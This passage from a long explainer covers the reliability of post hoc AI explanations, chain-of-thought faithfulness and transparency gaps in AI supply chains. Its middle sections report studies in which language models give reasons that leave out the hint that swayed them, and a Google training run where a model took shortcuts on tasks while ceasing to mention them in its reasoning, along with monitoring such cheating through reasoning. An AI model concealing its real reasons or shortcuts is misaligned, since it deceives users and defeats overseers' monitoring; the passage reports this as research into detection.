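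Patel got more reassuring results by testing a different change. He trained a model to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Then, without changing the model, he replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, as a data engineer might do. He explained the model's output for 120 people before and after, and compared the difference with the variation from rerunning each explanation method on the same data. The credit that SHAP, one of these methods, gave to age changed by more than this variation with all six sets of bands. For 45–94% of people, depending on the bands, the change was large even though the predicted answer stayed the same. But the ranking of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically identical.

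For LIME, the credit for age moved by more than the noise in only two of the six versions, but LIME's repeated runs were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's, which made real shifts harder to detect. Patel's rankings may have held up better than those of Hwang and colleagues partly because Hwang's team drew a new set of comparison people for each run, while Patel describes a single set of 40.

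When a rejection letter ranks its reasons, a reason's rank may also affect how far it can be trusted. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared how different models trained on Taiwanese credit-card data ranked features. The strongest and weakest features tended to keep their ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. The study used one dataset and one type of model, but it suggests that a lender should be more careful about the fourth reason in a letter than the first. A dishonest company can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

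### What credit scores cannot settle

More computing power would reduce the differences between runs, but some limits would remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites impossibility results showing that no attribution method can have all the properties people intuitively want across broad classes of models. A model with one feature is enough to see how a correct SHAP value can fail to answer a simple question. Suppose the comparison people have two, four and six years of experience, and the applicant has four:

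| Years of experience | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 (the applicant) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 4 and give the applicant a 3, so SHAP assigns −1 to her experience in both. Two more years of experience would raise her score to 7 under model A but lower it to 2 under model B. She can't tell from the −1 whether to gain experience or hide it. A counterfactual would answer that question, and in this case so would LIME.

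Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and its reader doesn't know which cases those are. She would rather call these explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". She also shows heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. For one photo, the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute. Other heat maps have still looked plausible when the network's weights were random.

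### Whether explanations help people find errors

Some of the best evidence in favour of post hoc explanations comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label anything with a snowy background as a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction.

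| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students had an advantage over a recruiter because the classifier had one glaring fault that anyone could name once they saw it. There was also no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

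In another, more realistic experiment, a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on the usual test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the messages' headers. On real websites about religion, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the websites. After reading a few explanations, people recruited online with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier, although choosing by accuracy on the usual test would have led them to the worse one.

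In both experiments, the mistake was visible in features that the explanation could include. The mistake in the misread CV is harder to spot, because "one year of employment" looks sensible to anyone who hasn't seen the original.

### When a language model writes out its reasons

A large language model can produce an explanation in ordinary sentences, and many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, because the reason it gives can differ from the one that led to the answer.

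To test whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of this kind, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the average was 53.9%. A recruiter who adds "I wasn't impressed by this one" to a request for an assessment may therefore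 get one that repeats her opinion but gives other reasons for it.

These percentages are less precise than they appear. Three methods of judging whether the text acknowledged a hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Acknowledgment rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

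The final answer, which is the text most users see, may disclose less about the causes of a decision than the model's reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words related to the hints and found them in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Final answers normally leave out much of the reasoning, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But an applicant who receives only the final answer could miss a cause that the full reasoning mentions.

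The results can be read more generously. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may omit a hint because its limited computing budget left its reasoning incomplete. The applicant still lacks the real reason, but a developer might fix an incomplete account by allowing a longer one. Models trained to reason at length are also more faithful than others, though "far from perfect", according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

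Hint tests may also make written reasoning look less faithful than other tests would, because a model can use a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as it might for a long calculation. Researchers can also test faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. The effect varies a lot by task. In some cases the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working one out.

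### Google's training error

Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a good grade without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

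Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

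### When a rough explanation is good enough

People can accept most of these findings and still defend post hoc explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticizes such explanations but still treats them as simplified models that are worth having if they help people predict and control a system. An explanation can leave out much of the detail and still be useful, provided that the parts people rely on are accurate.

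Explanations produced after a decision are easiest to rely on in debugging, because an engineer can test them. If an explanation says that snow influenced a classifier's decision to label an animal a wolf, she can paste the wolf onto a beach and check whether the label changes. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only an hour. This works as long as she can run the model herself and doesn't take an explanation that reveals no problem as proof that there isn't one.

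Rudin's one wrong explanation in ten matters much more in an appeal, because a rejected applicant usually can't run the model to check it. The company has to check the explanation before it sends the letter. It can change the fact that the explanation names, run the model again, and see whether the score moves as expected. It can also generate the explanation several times to see whether the main reason stays the same. One of the larger tests by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain decisions about 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one disputed decision would take less than a minute. The company should settle on the method and the comparison group before any dispute begins. Otherwise, it can try different ones and send the most convenient result.

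The applicant must also be able to check the reason, which rules out "insufficient relevant experience". Even a well-checked reason is little help in detecting discrimination, which shows up in comparisons between groups, like those reporters made in Rotterdam. These checks all require someone who can run the whole system, which is rarely possible when a company has to combine explanations from several suppliers.

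Written reasoning can also help detect problems. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating by another language model during training on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. An admission in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate, even if many cases contain none. But if the reasoning doesn't mention an applicant's age, a hiring company can't treat that as evidence that age played no part. It would learn more by changing the age on the CV and running the model again.

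## What each company in a supply chain cannot see

An employer can test its hiring product by altering a CV and checking whether the score changes. But if the product combines software from five companies, the employer can't tell whose software caused the change, and it may not know that five companies are involved. Cobbe and colleagues describe this limit as the accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but it often can't find out about companies further along the chain. Even a company that can list all its suppliers may have no idea how they trained or tested their models.

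### One rejection from five positions

The applicant with the misread CV scored 0.35 when she should have scored 0.65. This is roughly what each party would know about it:

| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model company | The web text it used for training | That its model helps to read CVs |
| Scoring company | Its formula, and the "one year" it received | That the CV lists seven years, or where the employer set the cut-off |
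| Hiring-product company | The CV, the score and the cut-off | Which tool extracted the dates, or how anyone tested it |
| Employer | The CV, the score, the cut-off and what the job requires | That anyone besides the hiring-product company took part |
| Applicant | Her real work history and the rejection | Her score, the cut-off, and whether a person or a program decided |

Anyone who knew both that the CV lists seven years and that the scoring model received the number 1 would see the mistake. The applicant knows the first fact and the scoring company knows the second, but they have no contact with each other. The employer has the CV but would need to see the extracted table to notice anything wrong.

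In the EU, the applicant could try to trace the scoring company through data protection law. Cobbe and colleagues cite court rulings that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But if the employer doesn't know, it can give her categories of recipient instead, such as "IT service providers", which would not help her much. The right also covers only companies that received her data, so if the extraction company runs the base model on its own servers, she could not use the right to identify the company that trained the model.

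Suppliers know just as little about what happens downstream. According to Cobbe and colleagues, sellers of AI services do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend to do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of base models on how much they disclose. Even IBM, which came first with 95 points out of 100, reported that it lacked information from its business customers about how much they used its models and for what.

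This makes it hard to assess risks in advance, because an assessment has to combine how often something goes wrong with how much harm it does. The extraction company might know that its tool misreads one in ten two-column CVs, but not that employers reject people because of the result. The employer knows how a rejection affects an applicant, but not the error rate. Cobbe and colleagues think that the accountability horizon makes effective risk management difficult, if not impossible. That seems too pessimistic for this example, because the employer could have run fifty old CVs through the product before buying it, including some with two columns, and looked for odd scores.

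### Evidence that only looks independent

Hopkins and colleagues measure the horizon in steps along the arrows of the supply-chain graph. A participant with a horizon of m steps knows every component up to m steps upstream and how those components depend on each other, but cannot see interactions between components further away. Counting from the employer, the hiring product is one step away, the scoring model two, the extraction tool three, and the base model and OCR program four. An employer with m = 2 does not know about the extraction tool or anything further upstream.

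Suppose the employer doubts the applicant's score and buys a second opinion from an unrelated company, whose scoring model gets its facts from the same extraction tool. Both models receive the same wrong dates, and both products reject her. The employer takes the second rejection as confirmation of the first.

If two separate tools each misread 5% of CVs and their errors were independent, both would misread the same CV about once in 400 cases. If two suppliers share one tool, both get a misread CV once in 20 cases. Separate tools would probably do worse than one in 400, since a page that is hard for one to read may be hard for the other, but the employer can't estimate the overlap without knowing which tools its suppliers use.

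A hidden source can also make a test unreliable. Suppose the extraction company bought its CVs from a data broker, who had copied them from personal websites. The company uses most of them for fine-tuning and keeps the rest to test the tool. It doesn't know that the base model's training text included the same websites. The tool may do well on the test because the base model was already trained on those CVs, and then do worse on new ones. Hopkins and colleagues use a graph of this shape to illustrate hidden interactions, and warn that the resulting model may be overconfident about the data that appear twice. The extraction company would probably struggle to check for this overlap, because none of the 13 developers in the Index adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their test data.

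Companies in a supply chain can share a provider as well as a dataset. Cobbe and colleagues describe a chain in which one large provider runs the servers for a company's AI service, supplies another AI service to a second company, and hosts the finished application. A customer that contracts with several firms to reduce its dependence on any one may still rely on a single provider that serves them all.

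Chains can also loop. A language model's output may end up on websites that its developer later collects as training data for the next version. If the loop is longer than m steps, a company inside it can't tell that its model is partly trained on its own output.

### Why a fine-tuned model doesn't reveal its base

Ordinary software usually comes with a list of the packages it needs, but a model's weights contain no such list. After fine-tuning, each weight is the sum of its value in the base model and the change that the new training made:

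final weight = base weight + change

A final weight of 0.7 could have come from a base weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.2, or from a base weight of 0.9 and a change of −0.2, and nobody can tell which from the final weight alone. Hopkins and colleagues define the general problem in the same way, saying that different combinations of components can produce final models that behave identically, so nobody can work back from the behaviour to a single set of components.

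Someone can trace a product to its base model by comparing the two models' weights, but they need access to both sets and must first guess the right base model. A company can also train its model on another model's answers, and then the two may have no weights in common. Only seven of the 13 developers in the Index disclosed which other models theirs derived from.

### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. Its list price was a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's, Anthropic's model, and it scored slightly higher on Cursor's own test, 61.3 against 58.2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a co-founder, Aman Sanger, told Bloomberg the model was trained only on code. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials presented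 Composer 2 as a new Cursor model and named no other company's model as its base.

A user then found a model identifier in Cursor's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model, that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (The Decoder credits Moonshot's own staff with the discovery, but cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* credits a developer.) Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi as the base. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Sanger conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog."

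Customers therefore hadn't known which base model Cursor used, which country it came from, or that Cursor used it through a third company, Fireworks AI. Sanger's remark about code could have been true only of Cursor's own share of the training, since Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model. Robinson's "quarter" is also hard to interpret because it measures how much computation each stage took, not how much it shaped the model's behaviour. A short stage can have a large effect, as the last one did for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

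Fine-tuning an open model is common practice, and The Decoder sees nothing wrong with it. It is less clear whether Cursor complied with Kimi K2.5's licence. As cozypet quotes it, the licence requires a product that uses Kimi K2.5 or a model derived from it to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's interface displayed only "Composer 2", and cozypet believes that Moonshot wrote the clause for exactly this situation.

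But Moonshot, the company with most reason to complain, congratulated Cursor. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks. It did not mention the display clause, so outsiders can't tell whether the partnership had different terms. On this evidence, Cursor failed to tell its customers something they would reasonably want to know, but nobody has shown that it used the model without permission.

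The omission mattered to some people for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had told the committees it planned to explore phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk". A customer with the same worry could not have acted on it in March without the identifier. The name Kimi K2.5 lets the customer see only one step further up the supply chain, because it doesn't show what Moonshot used to train the model.

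### Contracts, interfaces and silent updates

Cursor's users were lucky that there was an identifier to find. A customer who rents a model usually sends data to the supplier's servers and gets back an output, and the supplier decides what else to reveal. The customer can still run LIME or SHAP, but can't study the model's neurons, calculate influence functions or compare the model's weights with those of a suspected base model.

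The contracts favour the supplier too. Cobbe and colleagues find that most customers have to accept standard terms without negotiation. Suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use it. They can also restrict an interface to avoid scrutiny, so it is risky for researchers to depend on one.

A supplier can replace the model behind an interface without the customer having to change anything. If the extraction company updates its tool in May, an applicant who was rejected in April and appeals in June may get an explanation of a system that no longer exists. Cobbe and colleagues point out that customers may not notice an update or may lack the means to retest the product.

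All 13 developers in the Index published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering versions and retiring old ones. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later, it said it did not publicly disclose its versioning protocols for the Nova models, though its cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

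### Chains that form while the system runs

So far, the hiring example has used the same components for every applicant. Cobbe and colleagues describe systems in which the data determine which components are used. A camera service that detects a face might send the picture to a second company's service to identify the person, and the identification might trigger a third system to raise an alarm. They note that the full structure of such a chain may be clear only after it has produced a result.

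AI agents choose their own tools as they work, so a company that uses one normally can't know in advance which suppliers will contribute to a decision. Suppose a hiring product used an agent that could call on ten outside services, such as a translator, a web search and a database of professional licences. Ignoring the order of the calls, it could use 1,024 different combinations of them. It might use none for one applicant, but search for another's name because of a gap between her jobs, and read a page about somebody else. The company could list the services used for her application afterwards only if it had recorded the agent's calls.

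Nine of the 13 developers in the Index disclosed which agent protocols (standard ways for a model to connect to outside tools) their models support. That helps a customer find out which kinds of tools an agent could connect to, but not which ones it used on a given occasion.

### What developers disclose about base models

The Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much base-model companies make public. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company states the size of its training data. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. They contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to prepare reports on their main models. With help from an AI agent, they compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.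 The companies could then challenge the results or supply more information.

The average was 40.69 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. After IBM's 95, the next highest scores were 72 for Writer and 66 for AI21 Labs, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The weakest areas were these:

| Area | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
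| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and related resources | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |

Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for the properties of their data. The extraction company would need to know these properties to judge whether the base model had already seen its test CVs.

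The drop from 58 to 40.69 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the Index, and all four scored below the average. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of 6 points instead of 17. Even that comparison is imperfect because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also notes that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as those that companies prepared, partly because companies can include facts that outsiders cannot find.

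Even so, some companies clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the equivalent information about its newer model. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before. The other two, IBM and Writer, scored higher, which kept the average from falling further.

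Companies usually say they withhold information to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's report describes the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google says, more specifically, that details of the training data could help someone poison it and that figures for computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from naming their sources.

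These reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference results from what each company chose to disclose. Disclosure may have been less risky for IBM, since it put the cost of its model at only $10 million and sells to businesses that ask for such information.

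### Missing records for models that anyone can download

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of its indicators to 41 releases of models that anyone can download, using documents available up to August 2026. The developers of 27 releases shared little beyond the weights, while those of the other 14 also shared training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every score.

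The first group met 5.19 of the 24 indicators on average and the second 16.07. Sharing the data would be expected to raise the score, since some indicators ask for exactly that. The details of the first group are more revealing:

| Information disclosed | Releases out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 |
| Mix of languages in the data | 2 |
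| Main public datasets used | 1 |
| Mix of subjects in the data | 0 |

A company that downloads one of these models can therefore usually find out how much text went into it but not where the text came from. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its data. Some models are fully documented, including those in Islam and Zaman's second group, but few well-known releases are.

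Newer versions often come with less information than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and the proportion of each, but its reports on later versions had no equivalent list. Some of the lower scores may reflect missing paperwork, because the audit counted an older document only if the developer stated that it still applied. A company that reused the same data without saying so would lose the points. But a downstream company couldn't safely assume that the old list was still correct either.

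All these counts cover prominent developers. Sites such as Hugging Face also host models that other people have fine-tuned from these developers' releases, and the counts don't show how many of those models name their base model or their data. Islam and Zaman cite earlier audits of model repositories that found persistent gaps in the records of datasets, biases and licences. If the extraction company had started from an undocumented model on such a site, it could have answered all the scoring company's questions without knowing what was in the original training data.

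## How explanations lose accuracy as they pass between companies

Suppose an employer has to explain a rejection in terms of the applicant's CV, and every supplier agrees to help. The scoring company explains how its score depends on the recorded years and qualifications, the extraction company explains how those records depend on the text it received, and the OCR company explains its own program. Somebody then has to combine these into one account of how the CV affected the score, which Hopkins and colleagues call a supply-chain explanation. They compare it with an end-to-end explanation, which someone who can test the whole system computes directly. The two explanations can diverge as the chain gets longer, even if every supplier is honest.

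### Combining the suppliers' explanations

The comparison uses local linear explanations such as LIME's, which use a list of slopes to describe a model's behaviour near one person's record. A slope is the change in the output when one input rises by one unit. Slopes from different companies combine by the chain rule of calculus. If one more year on the CV adds one year to the extracted table, and one more year in the table adds 0.05 to the score, then one more year on the CV adds 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 to the score. A company with several suppliers multiplies the slopes for each one and adds the results.

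The whole system is the composite function f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where h is the last company's own model and f₁ to fₙ lead from the CV to the suppliers' outputs. If E stands for the exact slopes and Ê for a company's estimate of them, the last company calculates

Ê(f) = Ê(h, 1) × Ê(f₁) + … + Ê(h, n) × Ê(fₙ)

Here Ê(h, 1) is the estimated slope of h with respect to the first supplier's output, and so on.

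The formula omits any direct effect of x on h. For example, a hiring product that uses the score and also checks the CV for spelling mistakes would need an extra term for the spelling. This is easy to fix by treating x as another supplier with a perfectly accurate explanation.

The method could work fairly well for the applicant with the misread CV. Because the tool matched her jobs with the wrong dates, adding a year to her longest job on the page might not change the extracted total. The extraction company would then report a slope of 0, and the employer would learn that her years of work had no effect on her score, which the scoring company's explanation could not show by itself.

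### How small errors build up

In practice the slopes are estimates, because each company fits them to a limited number of altered records. Suppose that every true slope is 1, and that each company reports its own slope with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The true slope of the whole chain is also 1. The expected square of each reported slope is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, and for independent errors the expected square of the product is 1.04 multiplied by itself once per link. The typical error for n links is therefore

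√(1.04ⁿ − 1)

| Links in the chain | Typical error of the combined slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.69 |

After ten links, an explanation that should give a slope of 1 could easily give 0.5 or 1.7. Most of this error is ordinary accumulation, since ten independent errors of 0.2 would produce a combined error of 0.63 if they only added up. Compounding matters much more when the individual errors are large. With errors of 0.5, the combined error after ten links is 1.58 if they add and 2.88 if they multiply.

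Theorem 1 in the paper extends the calculation to models with many inputs and outputs. It numbers the models from 1, the furthest downstream, to d, the furthest upstream. Error here means the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and exact slopes.

expected error at model 1 ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (expected error at model d) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

C₃ = C₁ + kσ²

C₄ = C₂ × kσ²

σ² is the variance of the error in each reported slope, and k is the number of outputs that each model passes on. C₁ limits how much any single model can magnify a change in its inputs, and C₂ limits the slopes of the whole route from x to any upstream model's output. The part with C₃^(d−1) is the error of the company furthest upstream, which every later company multiplies. The rest comes from the errors that the later companies add.

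With slopes of 1 and errors of 0.2, C₃ is 1.04 and C₄ is 0.04. For three models the bound comes to 0.125, which is the square of the 0.35 in the table, so in this case the bound is exact. Whenever C₃ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The theorem assumes the following:

- Each model has only one supplier.
- The errors in the reported slopes are random, average zero, have the same variance, and are independent of each other and of everything upstream.
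- The slopes cannot exceed some fixed limit.
- Each model responds smoothly to tiny changes in its inputs, and the companies test only tiny changes.
- Every model passes on the same number of outputs, which just simplifies the formula.

The paper also lists a condition that the models' inputs average zero, but its proof instead uses the condition that the combined errors average zero, which follows from the assumption about random errors.

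Errors can also make one reason for rejecting an applicant look more important than another when it isn't. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a chain in which every model passes its inputs on unchanged, so all the features matter equally. Each company's random errors make some features look slightly more important than others, and these ratios multiply from company to company. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, then after ten links one of two equally important features will look at least two and a half times as important as the other about a third of the time. In this example, a rejection letter that ranked its reasons by importance would be ranking them by random error.

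The paper concludes that lawmakers who require explanations must either limit the depth and width of supply chains or demand greater accuracy from each supplier as the chain grows. In the ten-link example, every company would have to cut its error from 0.20 to about 0.06 to make the combined slope as accurate as one company's. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of test runs, so each company would need about ten times as many runs. It would also be hard to tell which company had missed its target. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the practices that make failures easy to identify and isolate in conventional ones.

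### The simulation

Hopkins and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks arranged in trees. Each model received the original 12-feature input and its suppliers' outputs. The researchers varied the number of levels (depth) and the number of suppliers per model (width). To imitate real supply chains, they made the models further upstream larger and trained them longer on more data. All the data were artificial, and the models learned to predict yes-or-no labels generated by a noisy formula.

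For each tree, the researchers explained the final output for 100 inputs in two ways. They ran LIME on the whole tree to get an end-to-end explanation, and they ran it on each model separately and combined the results by the chain rule. They repeated the exercise in 50 trials with new data and models, and compared the explanations on three measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Result in deeper and wider trees |
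|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Whether the two sets of slopes point in the same direction | Fell |
| Mean squared error | The squared difference between the slopes | Rose for the median input and for the 90th percentile |
| Recourse error | How much further a person must move to change the decision when following the supply-chain explanation | Rose |

For the tenth of inputs with the smallest errors, the squared error seemed to fall very slightly with depth. The recourse distance was longer with the supply-chain explanation at all three percentiles the researchers examined (the 10th, 50th and 90th), and the gap was largest at the 90th.

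These results support the direction of the theorem but can't show how large the problem is in a real hiring product. According to the paper, fitting a local explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, but the simulation used only 50 or 100, so each explanation was probably noisier than a careful company's would be. The end-to-end explanation was also a LIME estimate, so its noise added to the measured gap. Every model in the trees received x directly, so if the researchers used the formula exactly as printed, without a term for the direct effect of x, some of the gap came from that omission and not from errors passing between companies.

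Hopkins and colleagues measured only the explanations, so their simulation also doesn't show whether long chains make worse decisions. They point out that they could have run the same experiment on networks with random weights. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* nevertheless cites the simulation as evidence that performance degrades along chains of small models.

### Why the applicant has to change more

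The applicant needs another 0.25 points. Each year of employment adds 0.05 and each qualification adds 0.10. If a year and a qualification count as equally large steps, the shortest route to the cut-off is one more year and two more qualifications, a straight-line distance of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24.

Suppose errors along the chain swap the two slopes, so the employer tells her a year is worth 0.10 and a qualification 0.05. She now gains two years for every qualification. To reach the cut-off, she needs 2.5 years and 1.25 qualifications, a distance of 2.80. This is 0.56, or 25%, more than she would have needed with the right slopes, and the 0.56 is the recourse error.

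She is also likely to stop too early. By the employer's figures, two years and one qualification should be enough, but they would bring her score to only 0.55, and the employer would reject her again.

For a straight-line score, the steepest direction is the shortest route to the cut-off, so any error in direction adds effort. The distance she must go is the shortest distance divided by the cosine similarity, which is 0.8 in this example. At 0.5 the distance doubles, and at zero or below she never reaches the cut-off. Real models curve, so the end-to-end explanation isn't guaranteed to give the shortest route, but in the simulation it consistently gave a shorter one.

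If every slope were wrong by the same factor, her direction would not change. Squared error can therefore be a poor measure of how badly an explanation misleads someone.

### Chains that damp errors

Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on the expected error, so it doesn't show that errors grow in every chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* notes that components can dampen or cancel each other's effects as well as amplify them. If every true slope is 0.5 instead of 1, and the reported errors are still 0.2, C₃ is only 0.29 and the errors shrink as they pass along:

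| Links | True combined slope | Typical error | Error as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 105% |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 185% |

The error shrinks, but the true slope shrinks even faster, so the error grows relative to the slope. If the feature also affects the score by a more direct route, the applicant loses little, because the long route hardly affects the score. But if all her features pass through the same ten models, any comparison between them uses slopes that are mostly noise.

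Having more suppliers per model can make explanations more or less accurate. In *Adapting for AI*, a talk about the same project, Cen (2025) presented an earlier theorem for trees with d levels in which every model has m suppliers. For some choices of models, the expected error grows at least in proportion to m^d, which is 81 for three suppliers per model and four levels. With one supplier per model, m^d is 1 at any depth, so this version doesn't predict that explanations get worse along a simple chain. The theorem also doesn't rule out that more suppliers could help, since a model that averages its suppliers' outputs would partly cancel independent errors in their explanations.

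Explanations can also be worse than the bound suggests when other assumptions fail. If every company's method understates its slope by 10%, the errors no longer average zero, and after ten links the combined slope is 65% too low. More test runs would not fix this. Companies that use the same explanation tool with the same settings might well share such a bias.

### Which real chains fit

The hiring chain that motivates the paper fits the theorem badly. An OCR program reads a smudged digit as a 1 until the ink is dark enough to read as a 7, and then the extracted number of years jumps. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. Boosted trees have the same problem because their scores change only when a feature crosses a cut-off.

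A set of slopes also can't describe a chain of components that forms while the system runs. For example, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a workplace support chatbot in which an outside service checks whether an employee's message signals a mental health crisis, and the result determines which components handle the message next.

The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, because the extraction company can run its finished tool as a single model and explain it directly, even though it built the tool on another company's base model. Only the components that pass data to each other for every decision count towards the depth of the chain. In the hiring example, these are the OCR program, the extraction tool, the scoring model and the hiring product, which are four of the eight components in the full graph.

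The best fit is a chain of numerical scores, such as a bank's model that uses another company's credit score, provided that the models respond smoothly. Nobody seems to know how deep such chains usually are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to find relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Some of these relationships form loops with no clear upstream end. But a map of companies can't show how many models handle one loan application. This map's links also include investments and partnerships, not just supplies, and public documents omit private deals.

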